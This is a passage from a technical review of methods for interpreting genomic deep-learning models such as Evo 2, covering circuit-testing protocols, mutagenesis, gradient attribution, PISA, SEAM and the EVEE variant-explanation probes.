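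The models for SP1 and TBP may have relied on base composition, although Zhou and colleagues think that it confounds the explanations instead. The unbound sequences matched the bound ones in length and chromosome, but apparently not in GC content, so a model could score well by measuring composition. Deleting the highest-scoring bases also barely changed the predictions for these two proteins, as expected if the evidence were spread over the whole sequence. If so, an explanation that highlights no motif would be correct about the model, but the comparison with binding sites would wrongly count it as a failure.

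The audit covers maps of input bases, not circuits, but its proposed standards apply to both:

- **Minimum:** use at least three kinds of method, include random and shuffled controls, set numerical criteria in advance, and report results for all test sequences.
- **With more computation:** check that the explanation predicts the model's response to changes, compare it with a random baseline, and repeat the test in different settings, such as GC-rich and AT-rich regions.
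- **With a laboratory:** choose cases at random across the whole range of scores, register them before the experiment, and publish the failures.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a method's mathematical guarantees concern properties like whether the base scores add up to the prediction, not whether the highlighted bases matter in a cell. A biologist's judgment is not enough either, because people notice examples that fit their expectations. Nor is a model's accuracy, which can come from GC content. Laboratory tests alone are also insufficient, because they are expensive and researchers tend to test only their most promising cases.

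The requirement that different methods agree is more debatable. If a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either is enough, mutating one base at a time will miss both, while masking many bases together may find both. Both results are correct because the methods measure different effects. Researchers should find out why results differ, but a difference doesn't show that an explanation is wrong.

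### Ground truth from sequences and cells

Artificial sequences provide the cheapest ground truth. Researchers insert a motif at a known place in random DNA and vary its position, its spacing from other motifs and the GC content around it. For the GC-counting circuit from the start of this section, four kinds of sequence are enough:

| Sequence | Model's prediction | Binding in the cell |
|---|---|---|
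| motif, 60% GC | high | yes |
| no motif, 60% GC | high | no |
| motif, 40% GC | low | yes |
| no motif, 40% GC | low | no |

The cases in the first and last rows would be the most common in natural DNA, so the model would appear to have learned the motif. The middle rows show that it relies on a shortcut. Artificial sequences show only what the model responds to, so the last column has to come from an experiment. Random DNA may also be so unlike the training data that the model behaves unusually, so researchers should insert the same motifs into natural sequences too.

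Reporter assays can supply the missing measurements. Researchers place a DNA fragment next to a gene whose activity is easy to measure, such as one for a fluorescent protein, and put the construct into cells. To study splicing, they insert an exon with part of the introns on either side and measure how much of the RNA contains it. Large versions test thousands of designed sequences at once, including combinations that don't occur in nature. But a short fragment lacks its normal surroundings, and the result may hold only in the cell type tested.

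Saturation mutagenesis measures the effect of every possible single-base change in a region. The BRCA1 experiment comes close to this for parts of one gene. Researchers can use such data to check whether the bases that matter in the cell also matter to the circuit. But changing one base at a time cannot reveal whether two elements depend on each other, and a loss of gene function doesn't show whether splicing or the protein itself failed. Testing the claim that a GT works only with an open exon requires changing both elements in the same sequence and measuring the RNA.

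### A protocol for a splice-site circuit

Suppose a team wants to test its claim to have found the following circuit in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Early layers detect a GT and its neighbouring bases, a later layer brings in a signal from the exon's start, and an MLP raises the probability of intron-like bases only if both are present.

Before testing, the researchers list every edge of the circuit and the positions each one connects, and set the thresholds for success. The output they measure is the total log-probability of the 100 bases after the GT. They also record it base by base, because a circuit could match the total with errors that cancel out.

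They take 1,000 human exons, use half for discovery and half for testing, and keep related genes in the same half. Each exon comes in four versions: intact, with the GT just after the exon changed to CA, with the AG just before it changed to TC, and with both changes. These substitutions keep the GC content the same. Swapping the two letters of the GT would also keep it the same, but many exons end in G, so the swap would often create a new GT one base earlier.

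**Check the behaviour.** If $L$ is the log-probability of the next 100 bases, the interaction between the two elements is

$$I = L_{\text{intact}} - L_{\text{no GT}} - L_{\text{no start}} + L_{\text{neither}}.$$

If the model requires both elements, the values might be −120, −123, −123 and −123, which gives $I$ = 3. If each element contributes separately, they might be −120, −121.5, −121.5 and −123, which gives $I$ = 0. An interaction near zero would refute the claim before anyone examined the network's internals. This could well happen, because Evo 2 might recognise an open exon from its codons rather than its start.

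**Test the circuit.** The thresholds below are suggestions, and the team should apply them to the test half only.

| Test | Control | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the circuit and take all other signals from the version with both changes | 100 random circuits with the same number of edges in each layer | typical faithfulness below 0.85, or more than 5% of random circuits do as well |
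| Repeat with average values outside the circuit | the same random circuits | the circuit passes with only one kind of replacement |
| Remove the circuit from the intact run | predictions at start codons and in the middle of exons | the preference for intron-like bases survives, or the other predictions suffer as much |
| Replace only the exon-start signal with its value from the version without a start | an equally large random change at the same place | the log-probability does not fall towards −123 |
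| Remove one edge at a time | edges from random paths added to the circuit | many edges matter no more than the added ones |
| Use artificial exons with no known relatives | the same exons with their bases shuffled | the circuit works only on natural genes |

The last test shows whether the model has learned a general rule or memorised a sequence. The fourth test is the most specific to this claim, because a circuit can be sufficient as a whole even if the exon-start signal plays no part in it. If the behaviour survives the circuit's removal, the team should look for a backup before rejecting the circuit. The circuit may be one of several mechanisms, but the team could no longer claim that it is the only one.

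To test the circuit's stability, the team repeats the discovery on 100 resamples of the first 500 exons. With attribution patching, it computes each exon's edge scores once and repeats only the averaging and selection. At 0.21 seconds per run, and counting a backward pass as two forward ones, the scores take about seven minutes on one GPU. The random circuits take longer, about three hours for 50,000 runs. If the average Jaccard index is below 0.8, the team tests the edges that appear in most runs as a separate circuit. It also searches for a second circuit with a penalty for overlap. If a very different circuit passes every test in the table and does not use the exon-start signal, the claimed mechanism is at best one of two mechanisms.

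To test the biology, the team chooses 200 of the test exons at random from across the range of interaction values, including some where the model shows no interaction. It registers the predictions, then puts all four versions of each exon into a splicing reporter. Breaking the GT should stop splicing at that site whatever the circuit does, so this version is a control for the assay. Comparing the intact exon with the one without its start tests whether splicing in cells also depends on the start. If the cell uses the GT just as often in both, for example because it uses another AG nearby, the dependence is a property of Evo 2 and not of splicing in those cells.

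## What does a circuit add to simpler explanations of a genetic variant?

Researchers can explain much of a model's response to a variant without tracing the model's computation. They can change the input and record the output, or read information from the model's internal vectors. Most of these methods take far less work than finding a circuit, so the case for circuits depends on what the simpler methods miss.

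Suppose a variant in a human promoter changes TGACTCA, a binding site for the activator AP-1, to TGACCCA. A model trained on laboratory measurements predicts 200 RNA reads for the reference sequence and 100 for the variant, so the variant effect score is ln(100/200) = −0.69. The predicted drop could arise because the variant only destroys the AP-1 site, or because it also creates a site for a repressor, a protein that lowers gene activity. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues found a case of the second kind in a fruit-fly model, where one mutation turned an AP-1 site into a repressor's site (*Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*).

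### Changing every base

In-silico mutagenesis replaces each base in turn with each of the three alternatives, runs the model again and records the change in the output. For a 1,000-base promoter, this takes 3,000 runs plus one for the original sequence. Doing the same for the variant sequence gives a second map, and comparing the two maps separates the possible causes:

| Sequence | Reads if the variant only destroys the activator's site | Reads if it also creates a repressor's site |
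|---|---|---|
| reference | 200 | 200 |
| reference, another base of the site changed | 100 | 150 |
| variant | 100 | 100 |
| variant, another base of the site changed | 100 | 150 |

In the last column, losing the activator lowers the count by 50 reads, and gaining the repressor lowers it by another 50. A second mutation in the variant sequence removes the repressor's site and restores the 50 reads lost to the repressor. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* uses the same idea to find interactions, by changing one part of the sequence and measuring how the importance of the other parts changes.

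Changing one base at a time misses sites that can compensate for each other. Testing every pair of substitutions would find many of these sites, but a 1,000-base sequence has about 4.5 million pairs. The 8,192-base window used with Evo 2 has 302 million, and testing them all with the 7-billion-parameter version would take about two years on one GPU.

### Gradients instead of mutations

Gradient attribution applies the same estimate as attribution patching to the model's input. The input has four numbers at each position, a 1 for the base that is present and a 0 for each of the others. One forward pass and one backward pass produce the estimates for every base.

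The estimate has the same weakness here, because a real substitution is not a small change. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) add that a model can make accurate predictions for new sequences and still respond unevenly to small changes to any one of them, which makes its gradients unstable.

Part of each gradient is also meaningless for DNA, because the four inputs always add up to 1 and no substitution can raise them all together. Researchers therefore subtract the average of the four gradients. If the gradients for A, C, G and T are 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, the corrected values are 0.2, −0.2, 0 and 0. The estimated effect of replacing C with A is 0.4 both before and after the correction, but the C now appears to lower the output instead of slightly raising it.

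DeepSHAP, a related method, compares the sequence with shuffled versions of itself and divides the difference in the model's output among the bases. Its maps therefore show what distinguishes a promoter from shuffled DNA, not what a particular mutation would do.

### Where each base has its effect

Many models predict a measurement at every position, but an ordinary attribution map first reduces the whole profile to one number. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) instead uses PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution), which computes a separate attribution for each output position. The result is a grid of values $P_{i \to j}$, the contribution of input base $i$ to the output at position $j$.

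The grid can reveal effects that cancel out in the total. In a model that predicts how open fruit-fly DNA is, a repeat of the letters CA creates a dip about 50 bases wide in the prediction and raises it on either side. At one such repeat, the ordinary map showed no signal. When the researchers mutated 712 of these repeats in the model's input, the dip flattened but the predicted total number of reads hardly changed.

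For the invented promoter variant, PISA could show whether the 100 reads are lost everywhere or at just one of several places where transcription starts. It can also reveal laboratory artefacts. An enzyme that prefers to cut certain sequences affects the measurement only near the cut, so its preference appears as a narrow diagonal band in the grid. McAnany and colleagues used this pattern to remove the enzyme's bias from a model of nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA winds around.

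They then tested the corrected model in living yeast. A search algorithm chose three mutations that should move a nucleosome off a binding site in the *PHO5* promoter, and in the edited yeast the nucleosome moved as predicted. Only one of two further designs worked. These experiments test the model's predictions directly, but they are weaker evidence about the PISA grids, because the search didn't use the grids.

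PISA takes more computation than an ordinary attribution map because it repeats the attribution for every output. The software library tangermeme compares each sequence with 20 shuffled versions by default, so 1,000 output positions need 20,000 comparisons. In-silico mutagenesis can produce the same kind of input-by-output grid without extra runs, because each run already gives every output. With Evo 2, such a grid would show how much each later base contributes to a variant effect score, but not how the network carries the effect from one base to another. McAnany and colleagues do not yet have a formal method for extracting how motifs cooperate.

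### Grouping mutated sequences by mechanism

SEAM, the method of Seitz and colleagues, looks for interactions around one sequence by mutating many bases at once:

1. Make 100,000 versions of the sequence, typically with 10% of the bases mutated at random.
2. Compute an attribution map for each version.
3. Group the versions whose maps look alike.
4. Find the positions that distinguish each group.

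The last step measures how much each position varies within a group, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log_2 p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of sequences with base $b$. At a 10% mutation rate, a position that doesn't matter has an entropy of about 0.63 bits. The value is near 0 where a group needs a particular base, and above 0.63 where the group consists of sequences with a broken motif. For the invented variant, SEAM could put sequences with the activator's site, a broken site and the repressor's site into three groups and list the mutations that lead from one group to another.

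In the promoter of the human gene *PIK3R3*, SEAM found two mutations that together created a CAAT box, a common promoter motif. The pair raised the predicted activity and reversed the predicted direction of transcription. Either mutation alone had little effect, so in-silico mutagenesis of the reference would have missed them. The promoter already contained a start-site motif that became active only when the new CAAT box was nearby, so the model had learned something about how motifs interact.

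Seitz and colleagues compared each sequence with 100 shuffled ones, or 10 million comparisons for one promoter. That is practical for the small networks they studied, but would take Evo 2 more than two months on one GPU with an 8,192-base window. Plain gradients would cut this to about 18 hours. SEAM also relies on attribution maps, which can miss some interactions because they divide the output into separate contributions.

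### An explanation for 4.2 million variants

The methods so far explain one sequence at a time. EVEE, the Evo Variant Effect Explorer, covers every variant in the ClinVar database. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes how it uses the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2:

1. Run the reference and the variant through Evo 2 and subtract their internal vectors.
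2. Feed the differences to a probe, a small classifier trained on ClinVar labels, which estimates whether the variant causes disease.
3. Use other probes to predict annotations such as splice sites and protein domains, and record how much the variant changes each prediction. The result is a disruption profile.
4. Give the profile, the disease score and information about the gene to a language model, which writes an explanation.

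The disease probe looks at how the differences vary together across positions. *A Frozen Plant DNA Language Model for Computational Prioritization and Functional Annotation* describes the calculation in a version adapted for melons. If $\delta_t$ is the difference at position $t$, and $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices that shorten it, the probe starts from

$$C = \sum_t (A\delta_t)(B\delta_t)^\top.$$

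Averaging the changes across positions would lose this information. Suppose one variant changes two numbers by (1, 1) at one position and (−1, −1) at another, while a second variant changes them by (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average change is zero for both variants, but the two numbers move together under the first and in opposite directions under the second.

*EVEE* (Pearce et al., 2026) reports that its probe reaches an AUROC of 0.997 on 833,000 single-base variants and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were not in its training data. The probe also transfers to laboratory measurements on four disease genes, including BRCA1.

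Part of this accuracy, like that of Evo 2's own scores, may come from telling types of variant apart. Lu, Lin and Brandes found this problem in large models that score variants across the genome (*Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, 2026). Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of two types of variant, and 90% of one type and 10% of the other are harmful. A classifier that uses only the type gets an AUROC of 0.90, even though it cannot rank variants of the same type. Goodfire reports that EVEE also outperforms other methods within types, which is the more informative comparison.

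Another language model graded the written explanations for 154 well-studied variants. They scored 3.8 out of 5, against 2.8 for explanations written without Evo 2's disruption profiles. The profiles therefore add useful information, but Goodfire describes the explanations as hypotheses for experts to review. The probes can detect only the kinds of disruption that researchers trained them to recognise, though the list is long. The public dataset from Pearce and colleagues has about 4,900 probe outputs per variant.

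### Why a probe is not an explanation of the score

A probe, like an SAE feature, can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Suppose a vector holds two numbers, whether an AP-1 site is present and the local GC content, and later layers use only the second. A probe on the first number would detect AP-1 sites perfectly, but changing that number would not change the model's prediction.

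Another limitation of EVEE is that its disease score and disruption profile come from different probes. The profile can therefore describe a real change in Evo 2's vectors without explaining the disease score, and neither necessarily reflects the reason for Evo 2's own variant effect score. Ablating the direction that a probe reads would test whether Evo 2's own score depends on it.

Results from MAPS, EVEE's counterpart for proteins, suggest that the gap matters. Goodfire takes MAPS's disease score from layer 80 of a protein model and its disruption profile from layer 78. *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, by ching-goodfire, describes an earlier version in which 18 readings from the profile predicted disease with an AUROC of only 0.669. A simple likelihood score reached 0.873, and adding the profile raised it only to 0.879, so the profile described what had changed but lacked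 most of the information that predicted disease.

Some probes also detect very little that the model has computed. A MAPS-style probe for active sites scored 0.945, but a baseline given only the amino acid at each position scored 0.919. A substitution can therefore change the probe's output just by changing the amino acid.

The variant score in AlphaGenome Atlas avoids one of these gaps. According to Switzerland Omics (2026), the score uses weighted sums of 16 biological features, and some of the weights depend on the variant. The features' contributions are therefore part of the score's calculation, but they don't explain how each feature got its value.

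### Does the model follow the rule at all?

Before looking for a mechanism, researchers can check whether the model behaves as if it had one. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) does this for a rule about *E. coli* promoters. These promoters have two motifs, TTGACA and TATAAT, about 17 bases apart. When the second motif is weak, an AT-rich stretch before the first and a TGT just before the second can compensate, but only in those positions.

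The test has 650 sequences of 100 bases in eight classes, three of which matter most:

- **Broken:** TGTAAT replaces TATAAT.
- **Compensated:** the broken promoter also has both compensating elements in the right places.
- **Scrambled:** the composition is the same as in the compensated promoter, but the AT-rich stretch is between the two motifs, where it does not help.

A model that follows the rule should give the compensated sequence a higher log-probability than the broken or scrambled one. A model that only favours A and T should also score the compensated sequence above the broken one, but above the scrambled one no more often than chance.

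| Model | Prefers compensated to broken | Prefers compensated to scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 63% | 48% |
| Evo 2, 1 billion parameters | 60% | 46% |
| Nucleotide Transformer, 500 million | 54% | 40% |
| GROVER | 52% | 52% |
| Caduceus | 49% | 42% |
| hand-built rules with positions | 100% | 98% |
| the same rules without positions | 63% | 56% |

Only HyenaDNA's 63% differed significantly from chance. In the three models tested further, log-probability rose with AT content (correlations of 0.78 for HyenaDNA, 0.87 for Caduceus and 0.96 for Evo 2). None of the three reliably preferred motifs on the correct strand. The hand-built model has only about 100 parameters, but Cheng and Zhang wrote the biological rule into it, so it shows that the test is solvable without showing that a small model would learn the rule from DNA.

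The data support a finding of "no detectable positional rule" better than they support some of the paper's stronger claims. Evo 2 and Caduceus gave slightly higher scores when the AT-rich stretch was in the wrong place, by 0.55 and 0.75 log units. In HyenaDNA, the only model with published spreads for this experiment, a difference of that size is well within the noise. The claim that composition matters 46 times as much as position is based on comparing the effect of changing half of the background sequence with that of moving one nine-base element. A fairer comparison is between removing that element and moving it, and removing it had eight times the effect.

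The choice of models also limits the conclusion. HyenaDNA and the tested version of Nucleotide Transformer were trained on human DNA, so they had little chance to learn a bacterial rule. Evo 2 was trained on bacterial DNA too, but Cheng and Zhang tested only its smallest version, on sequences far shorter than the context it needs to recognise a ciliate's genetic code. Larger versions have learned at least one positional rule, the three-base reading frame of genes.

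Even so, a result like this can save a lot of work. If the output doesn't depend on the position of the AT-rich stretch, no circuit behind that output can implement the correct rule. A circuit search would still return components that might pass every faithfulness test, but they would only explain a preference for A and T. A probe could also mislead by finding position information that doesn't affect the output.

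Such tests take little compute for short sequences. Cheng and Zhang ran all 650 through every model in about four hours on one desktop computer. Long sequences take much more. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) used 16 A100 GPUs to score a million bases with the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

### What a circuit could add

Two models can respond identically to every single-base substitution in a sequence but compute their responses differently. Suppose the invented promoter needs both the AP-1 site and a partner site 40 bases away. One model detects the two sites separately and combines them at any distance. The other has a fixed template that requires them exactly 40 bases apart. In-silico mutagenesis changes one base at a time, which normally wouldn't move either site, so it could give the same results for both models. SEAM changes several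 bases at once, so it can move a site. In the fruit-fly model, it found a pair of mutations that shifted an AP-1 site by three bases. But it would distinguish the two models only if its random mutations happened to shift a site in this way. A circuit would show two separate detectors in one model and a single template in the other.

Because of this difference, if a person has a three-base deletion between the sites, the second model would wrongly predict that the promoter had already lost its activity, and the AP-1 variant would appear harmless. Researchers could discover this error by testing deletions, but they would first have to think of doing so, and knowing the circuit would lead them to that test.

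Failures that depend on a person's other variants could be common. *Genetic background shapes AI-predicted variant effects* ran models on thousands of human DNA backgrounds and found that the predicted effect of a clinical variant often changes with the background. Sampling can detect these changes, but a circuit could also show which signal the background alters and suggest what would happen in unsampled backgrounds. For example, the protein repeat circuit helps explain errors by showing that its copying heads lost influence as the two copies diverged.

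Circuits could also narrow the search for interactions. If signals from two motifs feed into the same feature, researchers can test that pair of motifs instead of 302 million pairs of substitutions. This would help even more with groups of three or more substitutions, because there are far too many to test them all.

### Why cheaper methods are often enough

No one has yet demonstrated any of these advantages for a variant in a DNA model, whereas input-level methods already have some experimental support. Besides the yeast edits, Seitz and colleagues cite laboratory tests that confirmed several motif rules found by applying attribution and mutation to DeepSTARR, a model of fruit-fly DNA.

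Circuit analysis takes far more computation and human time than mutagenesis. Evo 2 would take about three hours on one GPU to produce two complete mutagenesis maps of an 8,192-base window, one for the reference and one for the variant. A cross-layer transcoder might take 1,700 GPU-hours to train, and each full attribution graph would then take between two and 41 days. Reading one graph for each variant in EVEE, at one to two hours per graph, would take one person more than 2,000 years.

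A biologist usually wants to know which site a variant breaks and what happens in the cell. A mutagenesis map can suggest the site, and an experiment can check it. Nagai and colleagues warn that a misleading interpretation may come from a model that generalises poorly, not from the interpretation method. A circuit found in such a model can mislead for the same reason.

| Question | Method to try first | Is a circuit needed? |
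|---|---|---|
| Which bases affect the score? | in-silico mutagenesis or gradients | no |
| Where in the measured profile does the variant act? | PISA | no |
| Which nearby mutations change the mechanism? | SEAM | usually not, though SEAM can miss distant interactions and changes in spacing |
| Is the variant likely to cause disease? | a tested predictor such as EVEE | no |
| Has the model learned a known rule? | designed sequences | no |
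| Does the score depend on what a probe detects? | removing the probe's direction | no, one intervention is enough |
| How does distant evidence reach the variant? | patching | yes, for the full path |
| Do two variants get the same score for the same internal reason? | comparing their mutagenesis maps | yes, if the maps agree |
| On which untested sequences will the model fail? | designed sequences | it can suggest which ones to try |

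Finding a circuit is easiest to justify when one mechanism affects many variants. A circuit for how Evo 2 combines a splice site with an open exon could apply to thousands of scores, if researchers show that it works on exons they did not use to find it. For a single promoter variant, a reporter assay would usually be a better use of the same effort.
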